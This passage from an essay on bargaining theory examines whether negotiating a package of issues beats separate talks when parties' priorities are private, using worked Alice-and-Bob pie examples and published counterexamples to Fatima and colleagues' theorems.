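With five types and a long deadline, agreement could take until round nine. In the example, which has two types and two rounds, the parties agree by round two. The same limit applies to each group of pies if the parties bargain over several groups at once. A group with only one pie never needs the extra rounds, because the pie's weight cancels.

### Offers the procedure misses

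An offer designed for a single type of Bob may be a poor one when he could be any of several types. Suppose there are three pies and two rounds, δ is 1/2, and Alice's weights are (1, 1, 4). Bob is equally likely to have weights (4, 1, 1) or (1, 4, 1). Either type needs a payoff of at least 3 to accept.

Of the offers a (4, 1, 1) Bob would accept, the best for Alice gives him three quarters of the first pie. She would keep 5.25, but a (1, 4, 1) Bob would refuse, so the offer is worth only 2.625 to her on average. The offer aimed at a (1, 4, 1) Bob has the same average. In the model of Fatima and colleagues, both parties' types come from the same list, so Alice also considers an offer aimed at a Bob with her own weights. It would leave her with 3, and both of the Bobs she might actually face would accept it. She makes that offer under the rule, since 3 is more than 2.625.

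Alice can do much better by giving Bob three fifths of each of the first two pies. This is worth 2.4 + 0.6 = 3 to either type of Bob, so he accepts, and Alice keeps 4.8. This offer leaves Alice the most among those that both types would accept. It isn't on her list of candidates because the list includes only the offers that leave her the most while satisfying a single type. Since Alice gains by departing from the strategy that Fatima and colleagues assign her, their strategies are not an equilibrium in this game.

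Alice can fix this by considering sets of types. For each set she might want to satisfy, she finds the package that leaves her the most while giving every type in the set what he needs. This is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. She then compares her average payoffs from these packages. But *r* types form 2<sup>*r*</sup> − 1 such sets, which is 7 for three types and 1,023 for ten, so this method takes a lot of computation when the list of types is long.

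### Refusing in order to be misread

The procedure also assumes that Bob answers truthfully. With two rounds, he has no reason to mislead Alice, because he takes everything in round two whatever she believes, but with four rounds he may have a reason to.

In the earlier example with two pies, Alice is a (1, 2), Bob is a (5, 1) with probability 0.9, and δ = 1/2. We now assume Bob knows Alice's weights. In round three, Alice faces the same choice as in the two-round game, but with pies a quarter of the size. If she still has her original beliefs, she expects 2.16/4 = 0.54. If she is sure Bob is a (1, 2), she expects only 1.5/4 = 0.375. In round two, Bob has to leave her whatever she expects from round three, so he would like her to expect little.

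The procedure calculates Alice's first offer from her original beliefs. If a (5, 1) Bob refused, he would have to leave her 0.54 in round two. He would give her this from the second pie and keep 2.73. Alice therefore offers him 2.73 in round one, as 54.6 per cent of the first pie.

Suppose Bob refuses. Alice designed her offer for a (5, 1) Bob, so she concludes that she is facing a (1, 2) Bob and lowers her expectations to 0.375. Bob offers her that amount out of the second pie, she accepts, and he keeps 2.81. This is more than he would have got by accepting Alice's offer, which was meant to leave him indifferent between accepting and refusing.

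To remove the temptation, Alice would have to offer 56.25 per cent of the first pie instead of 54.6. The difference is small here. It arises because the procedure calculates what Bob will accept as if a refusal wouldn't change Alice's beliefs, but then changes them when he refuses. The limit on delay depends on the same assumption. If a (5, 1) Bob sometimes refuses offers meant for him, a refusal doesn't rule him out, and Alice can't count on shortening her list after each refusal.

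### When both sides are guessing

Fatima and colleagues analyse two arrangements. In one, each party knows only its own weights, and in the other, one party knows both sets of weights while the other party knows only its own. The example for the second arrangement swaps the roles. Alice now has weights (5, 1) and believes that Bob's weights are (1, 2) with probability 0.9, while Bob knows her weights. If she offers him three quarters of the second pie, he accepts if his weights are (1, 2) and she keeps 5.25, so the offer is worth 4.725 to her on average. An offer that Bob would accept with either set of weights is worth only 3 to her, so she again chooses the riskier offer.

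Whether Bob knows Alice's weights makes no difference in a two-round game, because he needs nothing from her in round two. But in a three-round game he has to get her agreement in round two, and to do that while giving up as little as possible, he needs to know which pie she values more.

In a three-round example, Bob's weights on the two pies are (5, 1) and Alice's are (1, 2). Alice can get 0.75 by waiting until round three. If Bob knows her weights, he offers her a share of the second pie worth 0.75 to her in round two and keeps 2.625. If he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that her weights are (5, 1), the same offer might fail and leave him with nothing, so it is worth 2.36 to him on average. An offer that Alice would accept with either set of weights would leave him only 1.5.

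So a Bob who is unsure about Alice has less to gain by refusing, and in round one he should accept 2.36 where a better-informed Bob would want 2.625, which helps Alice. But in this setting Bob also revises his beliefs when he receives an offer. If the way Alice divides the pies convinces him that she is a (1, 2), he will want 2.625 and reject an offer that gives him only 2.36.

Information other than weights can also be private. *On Efficient Procedures for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, a companion paper by Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, covers parties who know each other's weights but not each other's deadlines. Unlike a weight, a deadline matters even when there is only one pie to divide. If Bob has to stop after round one, refusing is worth nothing to him, so he will accept a share of zero. If both can continue to round two, he wants half. Alice therefore doesn't have to guess Bob's priorities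 when they bargain over each issue separately, but she still has to guess his deadline.

In a 2004 model by Fatima and colleagues, Alice can propose a set of packages that are equally good for her, and Bob chooses among them. This leaves her with less to guess than in the 2006 model, where she has to propose a single package.

### The cost of working out an offer

When preferences are known, the time needed to find the first offer is proportional to *mn*, the number of issues times the number of rounds. For the case where both parties are guessing, Fatima and colleagues put it at

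$$O\!\left(m\,\hat{\pi}\,r^3\,T\left(n-\tfrac{T}{2}\right)\right),\qquad T=\min(2r-1,\,n)$$

The *O* means that the time grows in proportion to the expression in brackets, up to a constant.

The factor *r*³ arises because Alice has to check *r* candidate offers against *r* types of Bob, and repeat the calculation for each of her own *r* possible types. She has to consider all of her possible types because Bob doesn't know which one she is, and predicting his answer requires working out what he thinks each possible Alice would do. The last part of the formula accounts for the rounds. The parties work back from round *n*, and after each refusal they do so again with new beliefs, up to *T* times.

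With ten issues, ten rounds and three types, the expression comes to 10,125, leaving aside π̂, compared with 100 when preferences are known. Doubling the number of issues doubles this figure. Doubling the number of types to six instead raises it to 108,000. If only one party is unsure of the other's preferences, the calculation takes about half as long, because it is shorter in every other round.

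The remaining factor, π̂, comes from ties. Suppose Alice's weights on four pies are (5, 6, 7, 8) and Bob's are (9, 6, 7, 8). The ratio of her weight to his is the same for the last three pies. If she knows his weights, she can concede these three in any order. If she is only guessing them, the order matters, because a Bob with different weights may accept one of the resulting packages and refuse another. Fatima and colleagues have her try all 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. Ten tied pies would have 3,628,800 orders. Fatima and colleagues assume that the number of tied issues is small and doesn't grow with the total number of issues.

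In the two-type example, Alice's payoff can depend heavily on how she breaks a tie. When she aims her offer at a (1, 2) Bob, whose weights match hers, the two pies tie for which to concede first. If she concedes the first pie first, both Bobs accept and she gets 1.5. If she concedes the second pie first, she offers him three quarters of it and none of the first. A (5, 1) Bob values that offer at only 0.75 and refuses, so her average payoff drops to 0.15. Yet the definition of π̂ leaves out the case where the two parties have the same weights, on the grounds that they then have nothing to trade.

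Trying every order can still miss the best package. Suppose Alice's weights are (1, 1) and Bob's are equally likely to be (2, 1) or (1, 2), again with two rounds and δ = 1/2. Offering half of each pie satisfies either Bob and leaves Alice 1, but conceding the pies one at a time never produces that offer. When Alice designs her offer for a Bob who shares her weights, each of the two possible orders has her give up one whole pie and keep the other, which only one of the two Bobs would accept. Her best expected payoff from any offer the procedure tries is 0.625. To find the even split, Alice must also search mixtures of tied packages, which the linear programme does automatically.

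### Issues that affect one another

Fatima and colleagues also allow the issues to affect one another, in one way that keeps the calculation easy. They let the utility a party gets from issue *c* depend on how its share *x*<sub>*c*</sub> compares with its shares of the other issues:

$$u_c = K_c\,x_c+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\chi_j\,(x_c-x_j)$$

Here *K*<sub>*c*</sub> is the ordinary weight and the χ<sub>*j*</sub> are constants, positive or negative. Adding up over all the issues and collecting the terms in each share gives

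$$\sum_c u_c=\sum_c \bar K_c\,x_c,\qquad \bar K_c=K_c+\sum_j\chi_j-m\,\chi_c$$

The total is again a weighted sum of shares, so these issues behave like independent issues with different weights. For two pies with *K* = (1, 2) and χ = (2, 0), the new weights are (−1, 4). They add up to 3, as the old ones did, and the sum stays the same for any χ.

A negative weight means that the party would rather not have the pie. Fatima and colleagues apply their theorem to this case unchanged, including the rule that the last proposer takes everything. But if Alice proposes last and her weights are (−1, 4), taking both pies is worth 3 to her before discounting, while taking only the second is worth 4. If Bob wants the first pie or doesn't mind having it, Alice should give it to him in the last round. This changes the continuation values in every earlier round.

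Many real connections between issues don't fit the linear form. For example, a maintenance contract may be worth something to a chip company only if it also gets the licence, and a formula that adds up separate shares can't express that. The proposer may then have to approximate the best package, and how well that works depends on the kind of nonlinearity. If each further slice of a pie is worth less than the one before, and the pies don't interact, finding the best package for a given type is a problem with a single peak, and standard methods can approximate the solution as closely as needed. Cases like the licence and the contract are harder because several quite different packages may each be better than anything close to them, so a search that improves an offer step by step can stop at one that isn't the best.

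Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2009), in *An analysis of feasible solutions for multi-issue negotiation involving non-linear utility functions*, compare two ways around the problem. The parties can bargain over the whole package using linear approximations of their utilities, or they can bargain over each issue separately. Both methods yield an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In some cases, separate bargaining is better for one party and also gives a higher total utility.

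Another difficulty arises when each issue must go entirely to one side, as when two software agents divide tasks between them. *Approximate and Online Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2007) studies this case. In its example, Alice values two issues at 3 and 1, Bob values them at 1 and 5, there are two rounds, and δ is 1/2. Bob needs at least 3 to accept Alice's offer. If the issues were divisible, Alice would give him three fifths of the second one. Because they aren't, she has to give him all of it, so he gets 5 and she gets 3.

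With more issues, Alice can't simply work down a list of ratios, because the best package may leave out an issue with a good ratio in favor of two smaller ones that together come closer to what Bob needs. Choosing the best package is a 0–1 knapsack problem, in which each item is either included whole or left out. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Thirty issues allow more than a billion packages. So the offer may be hard to compute even if Alice knows Bob's preferences perfectly.

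Alice can instead accept a small error. Finding a package within a fraction ε of the best one takes time proportional to *nm*/ε², which is three million for thirty issues, ten rounds and an error of 1 per cent. When issues arise one after another and the parties are unsure how much they will value the later ones, the expected gap between the result of their strategies and the best possible outcome grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of issues.

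### Solving the game numerically

One can write out the bargaining game as a tree of moves and have a computer search for an equilibrium, instead of deriving a rule for the offers. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) proposes an algorithm that does this for any two-player game with a finite tree.

It builds on counterfactual regret minimisation, a method in which a program plays a game against itself many times. At every decision, the program records how much better each alternative would have done, called its regret, and then chooses alternatives with high regret more often. The solution is the average of the program's strategies across all the games. In its usual form, the method yields a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Such an equilibrium can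 include careless play at points that the players never reach.

Konicki and colleagues add beliefs, which are the probabilities a player gives to the situations it might be in. When a player can't tell these situations apart, as Alice can't tell one Bob from another, the program weights each situation by its probability. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each repetition. Where the rule doesn't apply, it ranks the situations by how plausible they are given the current strategies and divides the probability evenly among the most plausible ones. This condition on beliefs is weaker than the one in sequential equilibrium but much easier for a program to check.

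The algorithm would catch both problems described above, since it doesn't restrict the proposer to one candidate per type and it re-examines every refusal using the beliefs that follow from it. However, the proof that it converges covers only zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and bargaining isn't zero-sum. For other games the evidence is experimental. On about 2,000 test games derived from a card game, with payoffs on the order of ten, the most a player could gain by changing a single decision averaged about 0.01 or less.

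Konicki and colleagues also apply the method to bargaining. Two players divide a pool of items of up to three kinds, for example one of the first, four of the second and two of the third. Each player has private values for the items, chosen so that the whole pool is worth 10 to each player, and a private outside offer that it receives if the talks fail. The players take turns for five rounds, with a discount factor of 0.99. A player can accept the last offer, walk away, or propose a complete division of the pool. A player making a proposal can also truthfully disclose whether its outside offer is worth more than 5.

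This game is far larger than the examples with pies. The pool of seven items allows thirty divisions, and a player can make each proposal with or without the disclosure, so ten turns allow about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> sequences of proposals. The researchers therefore start with a smaller model of the game and enlarge it in steps. They solve the current model, use machine learning to find a good reply to the solution for each player, add some of those replies to the model and solve it again.

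Konicki and colleagues compare two versions of this procedure, one that solves each model for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium and one that solves for an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the bargaining game, averaged over 25 trials, both versions end up with strategies that neither player could improve on by much, and neither version is clearly faster. In the card game, the version with beliefs usually does better. Konicki and colleagues suggest that beliefs had little effect in the bargaining game because its models contained little hidden information. The main unknown was whether the other player's outside offer was high or low, and it stayed hidden only until that player disclosed it. The comparison is therefore a weak test of how much beliefs about priorities matter. It also doesn't show how the players would have done with separate offers, since every proposal in the game is a package.

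## Whether the package is still better for both sides

Fatima and colleagues conclude that the case for the package still holds when priorities are private. Their Theorem 12 states that the package procedure generates a Pareto optimal outcome, meaning that no other outcome is better for one party and no worse for the other. Their Theorem 13 states that the package is optimal for each party compared with simultaneous or sequential talks.

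Each proof is one paragraph long and repeats the argument for known preferences, replacing "utility" with "expected utility". For Theorem 12, the argument is that the proposer always picks the package with the highest expected utility among those that give the other party what it expects from the next round. For Theorem 13, the argument is that a package allows trade-offs across all the issues and separate talks do not, so each party must expect more from the package. The extensions of both results to talks where only one party is unsure, and to issues that affect one another, refer back to these proofs.

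The argument for Theorem 13 has the same gap as before, because trade-offs also raise what the other party can get by refusing. The blended offer closes this gap when preferences are known, at least for a comparison with fully separate pies, but a small example shows that the gap can remain when preferences are private.

### An example with three rounds

In this example, which is not from the 2006 paper, Alice and Bob have two pies, three rounds and a discount factor of 1/2, and Alice moves first. She values each pie at 1, and Bob knows this. Bob is either "first-pie Bob", with weights (0.9, 0.1), or "second-pie Bob", with weights (0.1, 0.9), and Alice thinks the two are equally likely.

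As usual, we work back from the last round.

- In round three each pie has shrunk to 1/4. Alice takes both, which are worth 0.5 to her.
- In round two each pie is 1/2, and Bob has to leave Alice 0.5. She doesn't mind which pie it comes from, so he gives her the whole of the pie he values less. He keeps the other one, worth 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 to him.
- In round one, then, either Bob accepts any offer worth at least 0.45 to him.

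If Alice knew which Bob she faced, she would offer him half of his favourite pie. That is worth exactly 0.45 to him, and she would keep 1.5.

Since she doesn't know, she can look for an offer that both Bobs would accept. If she offers *y*<sub>1</sub> of the first pie and *y*<sub>2</sub> of the second, it has to satisfy

$$0.9\,y_1+0.1\,y_2\ge 0.45 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1\,y_1+0.9\,y_2\ge 0.45$$

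Adding the two conditions gives *y*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 0.9, so Alice has to give up at least 0.9 of a pie in total. If she offers 0.45 of each pie, she meets both conditions while giving up exactly 0.9, and she keeps 1.1.

Or she can gamble that she faces first-pie Bob and offer half of the first pie. First-pie Bob accepts, and she keeps 1.5. Second-pie Bob values the offer at only 0.05, so he refuses and she gets 0.5 in round two. Her average is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, which is less than the 1.1 she gets from the pooling offer, so the pooling offer is her best package.

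When the pies are negotiated separately but simultaneously, Bob's weights cancel out and don't affect the split. Alice gets three quarters of each pie, worth 1.5 to her in total, and Bob gets a quarter of each, worth 0.25 to him in total whichever type he is. When the pies are negotiated one after the other, with three rounds for each, Alice gets a value of 0.75 from the first pie and half that from the second, for a total of 1.125.

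| How they bargain | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Package, if Alice knew Bob's weights | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Package, with Bob's weights private | 1.1 | 0.45 |
| Both pies at once, separately | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| One pie, then the other | 1.125 | 0.24 if his favourite comes first, 0.14 if not |

So Alice prefers separate talks, and both types of Bob prefer the package. This contradicts Theorem 13. Bob does better with the package because he can trade pies in round two, when he knows both parties' weights, and Alice has to match what that trade would give him. She can't make the same trade in round one because she doesn't know which pie to give him.

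Alice does slightly better even in sequential talks than with the package, but this result depends on treating each pie as a separate game. If a refusal on the first pie also delayed the second, Alice would offer Bob about 34 per cent of the first pie and end up with 1.04, a little less than the package gives her.

The preference for simultaneous separate talks is less fragile. Suppose Bob values his favourite pie at *p* and the other at 1 − *p*, with *p* above 1/2, and Alice thinks he prefers the first pie with probability *q*, which is at least 1/2. Her pooling offer gives her 2 − *p*, and her screening offer gives her 0.5 + *q* on average. Both are less than the 1.5 she gets from separate talks, unless *q* is 1. Even if Alice is 99 per cent sure which pie Bob prefers, she does slightly better by bargaining separately.

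This result arises partly because Alice weights the issues equally. When she knows Bob's weights, she gets 1.5 either way and the whole gain from bundling goes to Bob, so she has no gain to offset her loss when she doesn't know them. If she cared much more about some issues than others, she might still gain from the package.

Fatima and colleagues' method gives Alice even less than 1.1 here. It covers only offers of half of one pie or half of the other, each worth 1 to her on average. Because it leaves out the pooling offer, it again fails to find an equilibrium.

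### Where the blended offer breaks down

When preferences are known, the blended offer works because it gives Bob today the amount of each pie that he would keep tomorrow.

In the example, first-pie Bob would keep half a pie's worth of the first pie tomorrow, and second-pie Bob would keep the same amount of the second. Alice can therefore choose between two blends, each of which satisfies only one of the Bobs.

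She can't solve the problem by averaging the two packages. The average gives Bob a quarter of each pie, which is also the division they would reach in separate talks. Both types of Bob value that at 0.25 and would refuse it, because refusing gets them 0.45. If she instead combines what Bob gets in the two packages, he receives half of each pie and accepts whichever type he is, but her payoff is only 1. Half is more than he needs, so she can cut his share of each pie to 0.45, which is the pooling offer.

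The difficulty is that Alice doesn't know which pie Bob prefers. If she knew which one but not how strongly he preferred it, the blend would still work. Suppose Bob's weights are either (0.9, 0.1) or (0.6, 0.4). In both cases he would keep the first pie in round two, and half of it in round one is worth as much to him as waiting, so he accepts that offer. Alice keeps 1.5, the same as in separate talks, and Bob gets 0.45 or 0.3 instead of 0.25.

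The same reasoning works for any number of pies when there are three rounds and Bob knows Alice's weights. If all types of Bob would concede the pies to Alice in the same order, they would all propose the same division in round two. One blend then satisfies them all, and Alice can't do worse with the package.

### Efficiency before and after the types are known

The proof of Theorem 12 depends on Alice choosing her best offer, but she chooses among single packages before she knows Bob's type. In the example, no other single package that both types of Bob would accept gives her more than 1.1. The outcome may still not be ex post efficient, which requires that nobody could improve on it once the types are known.

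Suppose Bob prefers the first pie and has accepted 45 per cent of each. His share of the second pie is worth only 0.045 to him, so he could trade it to Alice for another 5 per cent of the first, which is worth the same to him. Alice would gain 0.45 and give up 0.05, so she would be 0.4 better off and he would be no worse off. The same 0.4 is lost under the pooling offer if Bob prefers the second pie.

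They lose this value because of how the pooling offer divides the pies, not because of delay. Fatima and colleagues also compare the procedures by the time of agreement, and the pooling offer looks perfect on that measure because everyone accepts it in round one.

Separate talks are also inefficient in this example. First-pie Bob ends up with a quarter of each pie, and he could trade his share of the second to Alice for another 2.8 per cent of the first. Alice would gain about 0.22 from the trade. The package leaves almost twice as much possible gain unrealised, even though it is Pareto optimal according to Theorem 12 and the paper calls separate talks possibly inefficient.

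The theorem also conflicts with the main example in the same paper. In that example, when a (1, 2) Bob refuses Alice's screening offer, he gets 1.5 and she gets nothing, whereas the pooling offer would have given each of them 1.5.

One could read "Pareto optimal" more loosely and judge the procedure by what each party expects before the types are known. The pooling offer also fails this test if the alternatives include plans that treat the two Bobs differently. Giving each Bob half of his favourite pie would raise Alice's expected payoff from 1.1 to 1.5 and leave both Bobs at 0.45. Alice could carry out that plan by letting Bob choose between two packages, but the procedure allows her to offer only one. The part of Theorem 12 that still holds is that a proposer who searches properly finds the best single package for itself.

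### Refusing in order to pass as another type

In the three-round example, Bob can't gain by misleading Alice. If he refuses her first offer, her next turn to propose comes in the last round, when she takes everything regardless of what she believes. So her beliefs don't affect how much he has to offer her in round two.

They do with a fourth round, because what she expects from round three then depends on which type of Bob she thinks she faces. Bob may gain by refusing an offer meant for his type and passing as the other, as in the four-round version of the main example. Fatima and colleagues' method does not account for this.

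An, Gatti and Lesser (2012) make the same objection in a published reply, *Bilateral bargaining with one-sided uncertain reserve prices*. In their counterexample, a seller and a buyer negotiate the prices of two items, each price between 0 and 90. There is time for five offers, starting with the seller's. The seller's weights on the two prices are (0.9, 0.1). The buyer's are (0.4, 0.6) with probability 0.9 and (0.9, 0.1) with probability 0.1. Each round of delay multiplies the seller's utility by 0.5 and the buyer's by 0.8.

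Under the method of Fatima and colleagues, the seller asks 76.6 for the first item and nothing for the second, an offer aimed at the buyer with weights (0.4, 0.6). This buyer gets 47.49 by accepting. But if the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that the weights are (0.9, 0.1) and will accept 30 for the first item and nothing for the second. The (0.4, 0.6) buyer gets 49.92 by refusing and then offering those prices, so the strategies are not an equilibrium.

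In a corrected equilibrium, the seller asks 69 for the first item instead of 76.6. The (0.4, 0.6) buyer gets 49.92 whether they accept or refuse, and accepts. The (0.9, 0.1) buyer would get only 22.32 by accepting, so they refuse, pay 30 in the next round and get 40.32. The seller's expected payoff is about 28.6. It would be 31.7 if the (0.4, 0.6) buyer accepted 76.6, so the possibility of imitation lowers it by about a tenth.

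An and colleagues trace the error to the order of the calculation. The method fixes every offer first and then adds the rule for updating beliefs after a refusal, but finding an equilibrium requires working out the offers and the rule together. They call the method's optimisation "myopic" because it does not account for a party refusing an offer in order to exploit that rule. They had already made this criticism in a shorter paper on the two-type case, *Bilateral Bargaining with One-Sided Two-Type Uncertainty*.

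They also report that Gatti and colleagues had found the same fault in talks with private deadlines. Fatima and colleagues study that setting in their companion paper and again conclude that the package is optimal for each party.

The counterexample uses a slightly different model, in which the parties' utilities shrink instead of the pies and each party has its own discount factor. These differences don't explain the failure, because the (5, 1) Bob also gains by refusing in the original model.

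To find a correct equilibrium, An and colleagues go through the possible patterns of behaviour. Some buyer types may refuse an offer that others accept, and when it is the buyer's turn to offer, the types may all make the same offer or split into groups. For each pattern, their algorithm works back from the deadline and then checks whether any type would gain by imitating another. It finds all the equilibria in which nobody chooses at random.

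They tested it on bargaining over a single price, with two to nine types of buyer, each with a different maximum price. At least one such equilibrium existed in about 99.7 per cent of the games, but many games had more than one. The average number of equilibria rose from 1.64 with two types and the shortest deadline to about 155 with nine types and the longest deadline. Package bargaining with private weights may also have several equilibria, in which case anyone claiming that the package is best for each party has to specify the equilibrium.

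Separate talks avoid the problem of imitation when only the weights are private. On a single pie, all types of Bob accept the same share, so he gains nothing by passing as another type. Separate talks lose this protection if the reserve price is private. In another example from An and colleagues, a buyer bargains over one item and values it at either 90 or 70. Under the method of Fatima and colleagues, the seller asks for about 52.8, and a buyer who values the item at 90 does better to refuse and offer 41.92, as a buyer who values it at 70 would.

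The two-item counterexample shows that the strategies are wrong, but it doesn't show that the package is worse for anyone. If the seller and buyer negotiated the two prices separately, they would immediately settle on 39.6 for each item. The seller would get 19.8, and either type of buyer would get 40.32. In the corrected package equilibrium, the seller expects 28.6, the (0.4, 0.6) buyer gets 49.92, and the (0.9, 0.1) buyer still gets 40.32. So the package is better for the seller and one type of buyer, and no worse for the other type.

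An and colleagues criticize only the strategies and don't discuss which procedure is best. The journal's page for the 2006 paper shows no correction, and the abstract by Fatima and colleagues still describes the package as "the optimal procedure for each party".

In the example where Alice values both pies at 1, she still does worse with the package than in separate talks when there is a fourth round. The most she could expect in round three is 0.361, which she would get if she were certain of Bob's type. In round two, Bob can therefore secure her agreement, whatever she believes, by giving her 0.361 out of the pie he values less, and he keeps 0.464. Alice has to leave either type of Bob at least that much in round one, so an offer that both types would accept leaves her at most 1.07. A screening offer gets her no more than that. In separate talks with four rounds, she would get 1.25.

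### What survives of the claim

With two rounds, the package is never worse for either party than separate talks, however many types and pies there are. In round two Bob takes everything, so in round one any type of Bob will accept a fraction δ of every pie, which is also the division they would reach in separate talks. Alice can propose this division as a package without knowing anything about Bob's weights, and she departs from it only if she expects to gain. Bob can always refuse her offer and get the same payoff as in separate talks.

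With three rounds, Bob still can't lose from the package, but Alice can. If Bob refuses her first offer, he can offer her in round two the amount of each pie that she would take in round three. She accepts this whatever her weights are, so he doesn't need to know them. The rest is worth as much to him as his share in separate talks. He may find a better proposal, and the better it is, the more Alice has to offer him in round one.

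Alice can do at least as well by bundling as by negotiating separately, even when she is unsure which pie Bob prefers. In the three-round version of Fatima and colleagues' main example, her screening offer is worth 2.30 to her on average, compared with 2.25 from separate talks. A (5, 1) Bob gets 2.625 from the package instead of 1.5, and a (1, 2) Bob gets 0.75 either way. If Alice thought a (5, 1) Bob was less likely, she would switch to a pooling offer worth 2.25 to her, the same as separate talks.

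Alice is safe in this case because a (1, 2) Bob has the same priorities as she does. They have nothing to trade, so the package doesn't raise what he can get by refusing. She can satisfy him with three quarters of the first pie, and a (5, 1) Bob would accept that too. But when she values both pies at 1 and the two Bobs have opposite priorities, each Bob can make a valuable trade in round two, and an offer that suits one is almost worthless to the other.

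## When an issue may hold no gain at all

In the pie-dividing model of Fatima and colleagues, Alice and Bob nearly always have something to agree on, because both want every pie. When they trade items instead, as in the rug example, neither can be sure that an item should change hands.

Suppose Bob owns two items that Alice might buy. Only Bob knows how much it would cost him to part with each one. Alice knows that each cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the two costs are unrelated. She makes one offer, and if Bob refuses it, there is no trade. He doesn't need to know what the items are worth to her, because he only has to compare her price with his cost.

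### One price for two items

Suppose each item is worth 1 to Alice. If she offers a price *p* for one item, Bob sells with probability *p*, and she makes *p*(1 − *p*) on average. Her best price is 0.5, at which Bob sells each item half the time and she earns an average of 0.25 per item, or 0.5 in total.

Now suppose she has to offer one price *P* for both. Bob's total cost lies between 0 and 2, but it is more likely to be near the middle than near either end, because a total close to 2 requires two high costs at once. For a price between 1 and 2, he refuses with probability (2 − *P*)²/2, so Alice earns on average

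$$(2-P)\left(1-\frac{(2-P)^2}{2}\right)$$

This is highest at a price of about 1.18. Bob accepts two times in three, and Alice earns 0.544.

A price of 1.18 is about 0.59 per item. If Alice offered that for each item separately, Bob would sell each one 59 per cent of the time and she would earn only 0.483. He accepts the bundle more often because a low cost on one item often offsets a high cost on the other. If his costs are 0.7 and 0.3, he would sell only the second item at separate prices of 0.5 but both items for 1.18.

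In the next example, each item is worth only 0.5 to Alice. Half the time, an item costs Bob more than it is worth to her, and he should keep it. With separate offers, her best price is 0.25 per item. Bob sells each item one time in four, and she earns 0.125 in total on average. With a bundle, her best price is two thirds for the pair. Bob accepts two times in nine, and she earns 0.074 on average.

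If Bob's costs are 0.1 and 0.8, he would sell the first item for 0.25 but would refuse 0.67 for both. In one of every eight bundles he does sell, one item costs him more than it is worth to Alice.

| Value of each item to Alice | Procedure | Alice | Bob | Largest possible joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate offers | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | Bundle | 0.544 | 0.274 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Separate offers | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
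| 0.5 | Bundle | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.25 |

Alice and Bob both prefer the bundle when every item is worth trading, and separate offers when half the items are not. Alice's preference switches when an item is worth about 0.86 to her. At that value, there is a 14 per cent chance that the item costs Bob more than it is worth to her.

Adding items makes the difference larger. With ten items worth 1 each to Alice, she earns about 3.45 from the bundle and 2.5 from separate offers. With ten items worth 0.5 each, she earns about 0.16 from the bundle and 0.625 from separate offers. Bob's average cost across ten items is usually close to 0.5. Alice can pay a little more than that per item and make a good profit if each is worth 1, but she has almost nothing left if each is worth 0.5. She could avoid part of this loss by pricing the items both singly and together and letting Bob choose, but an all-or-nothing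 rule forbids that.

### An easy item tied to a hard one

Alice may be more uncertain about Bob's cost for one item than for the other. Suppose that each item is worth 1 to Alice, and that she knows the first costs Bob nothing. The second costs him either 0 or 3, with equal probability.

If she makes separate offers, she can get the first item for a price of zero, or a penny if Bob needs some gain to accept. She offers the same for the second and gets it half the time, so her average payoff is 1.5. If she has to bundle the items, she can again offer zero, which Bob accepts only if the second item costs him nothing. That earns her 2 half the time, or 1 on average. The only other price worth considering is 3, which he would always accept, but the two items together are worth only 2 to her.

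When the second item costs Bob 3, he should keep it under any procedure. The bundle does harm because he keeps the first item too.

Heifetz and Ponsatí (2007), in *All in good time*, use this kind of loss to explain why negotiators so often bargain issue by issue, even though they give up trade-offs by doing so. They find that this approach has two advantages when information is private. It avoids tying a good deal on one issue to a bad deal on another when the parties don't both know from the start that the other issue offers no gain. It also keeps the problems that private information causes on a hard issue from affecting an issue that turns out to be easy.

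Trouble over a hard issue can also spread to the other issue, even when both are worth settling. This is a separate problem, and a single final offer does not show it well. Suppose the second item costs Bob 0 or 0.8, so that trading it always produces a gain. With separate offers, Alice still does best to offer zero for it and be refused half the time, for a total of 1.5. With a bundle, she would lose the first item too if he refused, so she offers 0.8, which he always accepts. She earns 1.2 and he makes 0.4 on average. Alice does worse than with separate offers, but the joint gain rises from 1.5 to 1.6.

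### Waiting for the other side to speak

In Heifetz and Ponsatí's model, the bargainers choose when to speak, and hard issues can then do harm by causing delay. They cite *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992), which uses a model of bargaining over a single item to explain why the parties would wait. The paper opens with a 1969 news report of an American and a North Korean general who sat facing each other in silence for four and a half hours while the American waited for the North Korean to propose a recess.

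In Cramton's model, a buyer and a seller each know their own valuation of the item and have only a probability distribution for the other's. They take turns making offers as in Rubinstein's game, except that either may make the first offer and both can wait as long as they like before making an offer. They lose value while they wait, and neither is sure that the item is worth trading.

A seller who says that the house is worth a great deal to her convinces nobody, since any seller could say it. Waiting is more convincing, because a party who expects a small gain loses much less from each day's delay than one who expects a large gain.

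In Cramton's equilibrium, both sides therefore begin by making no offer. As time passes, each lowers its estimate of the gain, because a party with more to gain would have made an offer by now. Either they realise that there is no gain and give up, or the less patient one makes an offer, which reveals its valuation. The other accepts at once or waits longer and makes a counter-offer, which the first accepts. They trade whenever there is a gain, after at most two offers, but the waiting uses up part of it. When neither side can be sure that a gain exists, no procedure can avoid some loss of this kind.

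Cramton works out how long the second wait has to be. Suppose Alice, the buyer, has made an offer that reveals her valuation. Let *g* be the joint gain given Bob's actual cost, and *g̃* the joint gain for a Bob who is only just willing to accept. If *g* is smaller than *g̃*, Bob waits until the fraction of value left is

$$\left(\frac{g}{\tilde g}\right)^{\delta}$$

where δ is the discount factor for the shortest possible time between offers. If the parties can answer each other almost instantly, δ is close to 1, and the fraction is simply *g*/*g̃*. A Bob with half the gain of the one who would just accept waits until half the value has gone.

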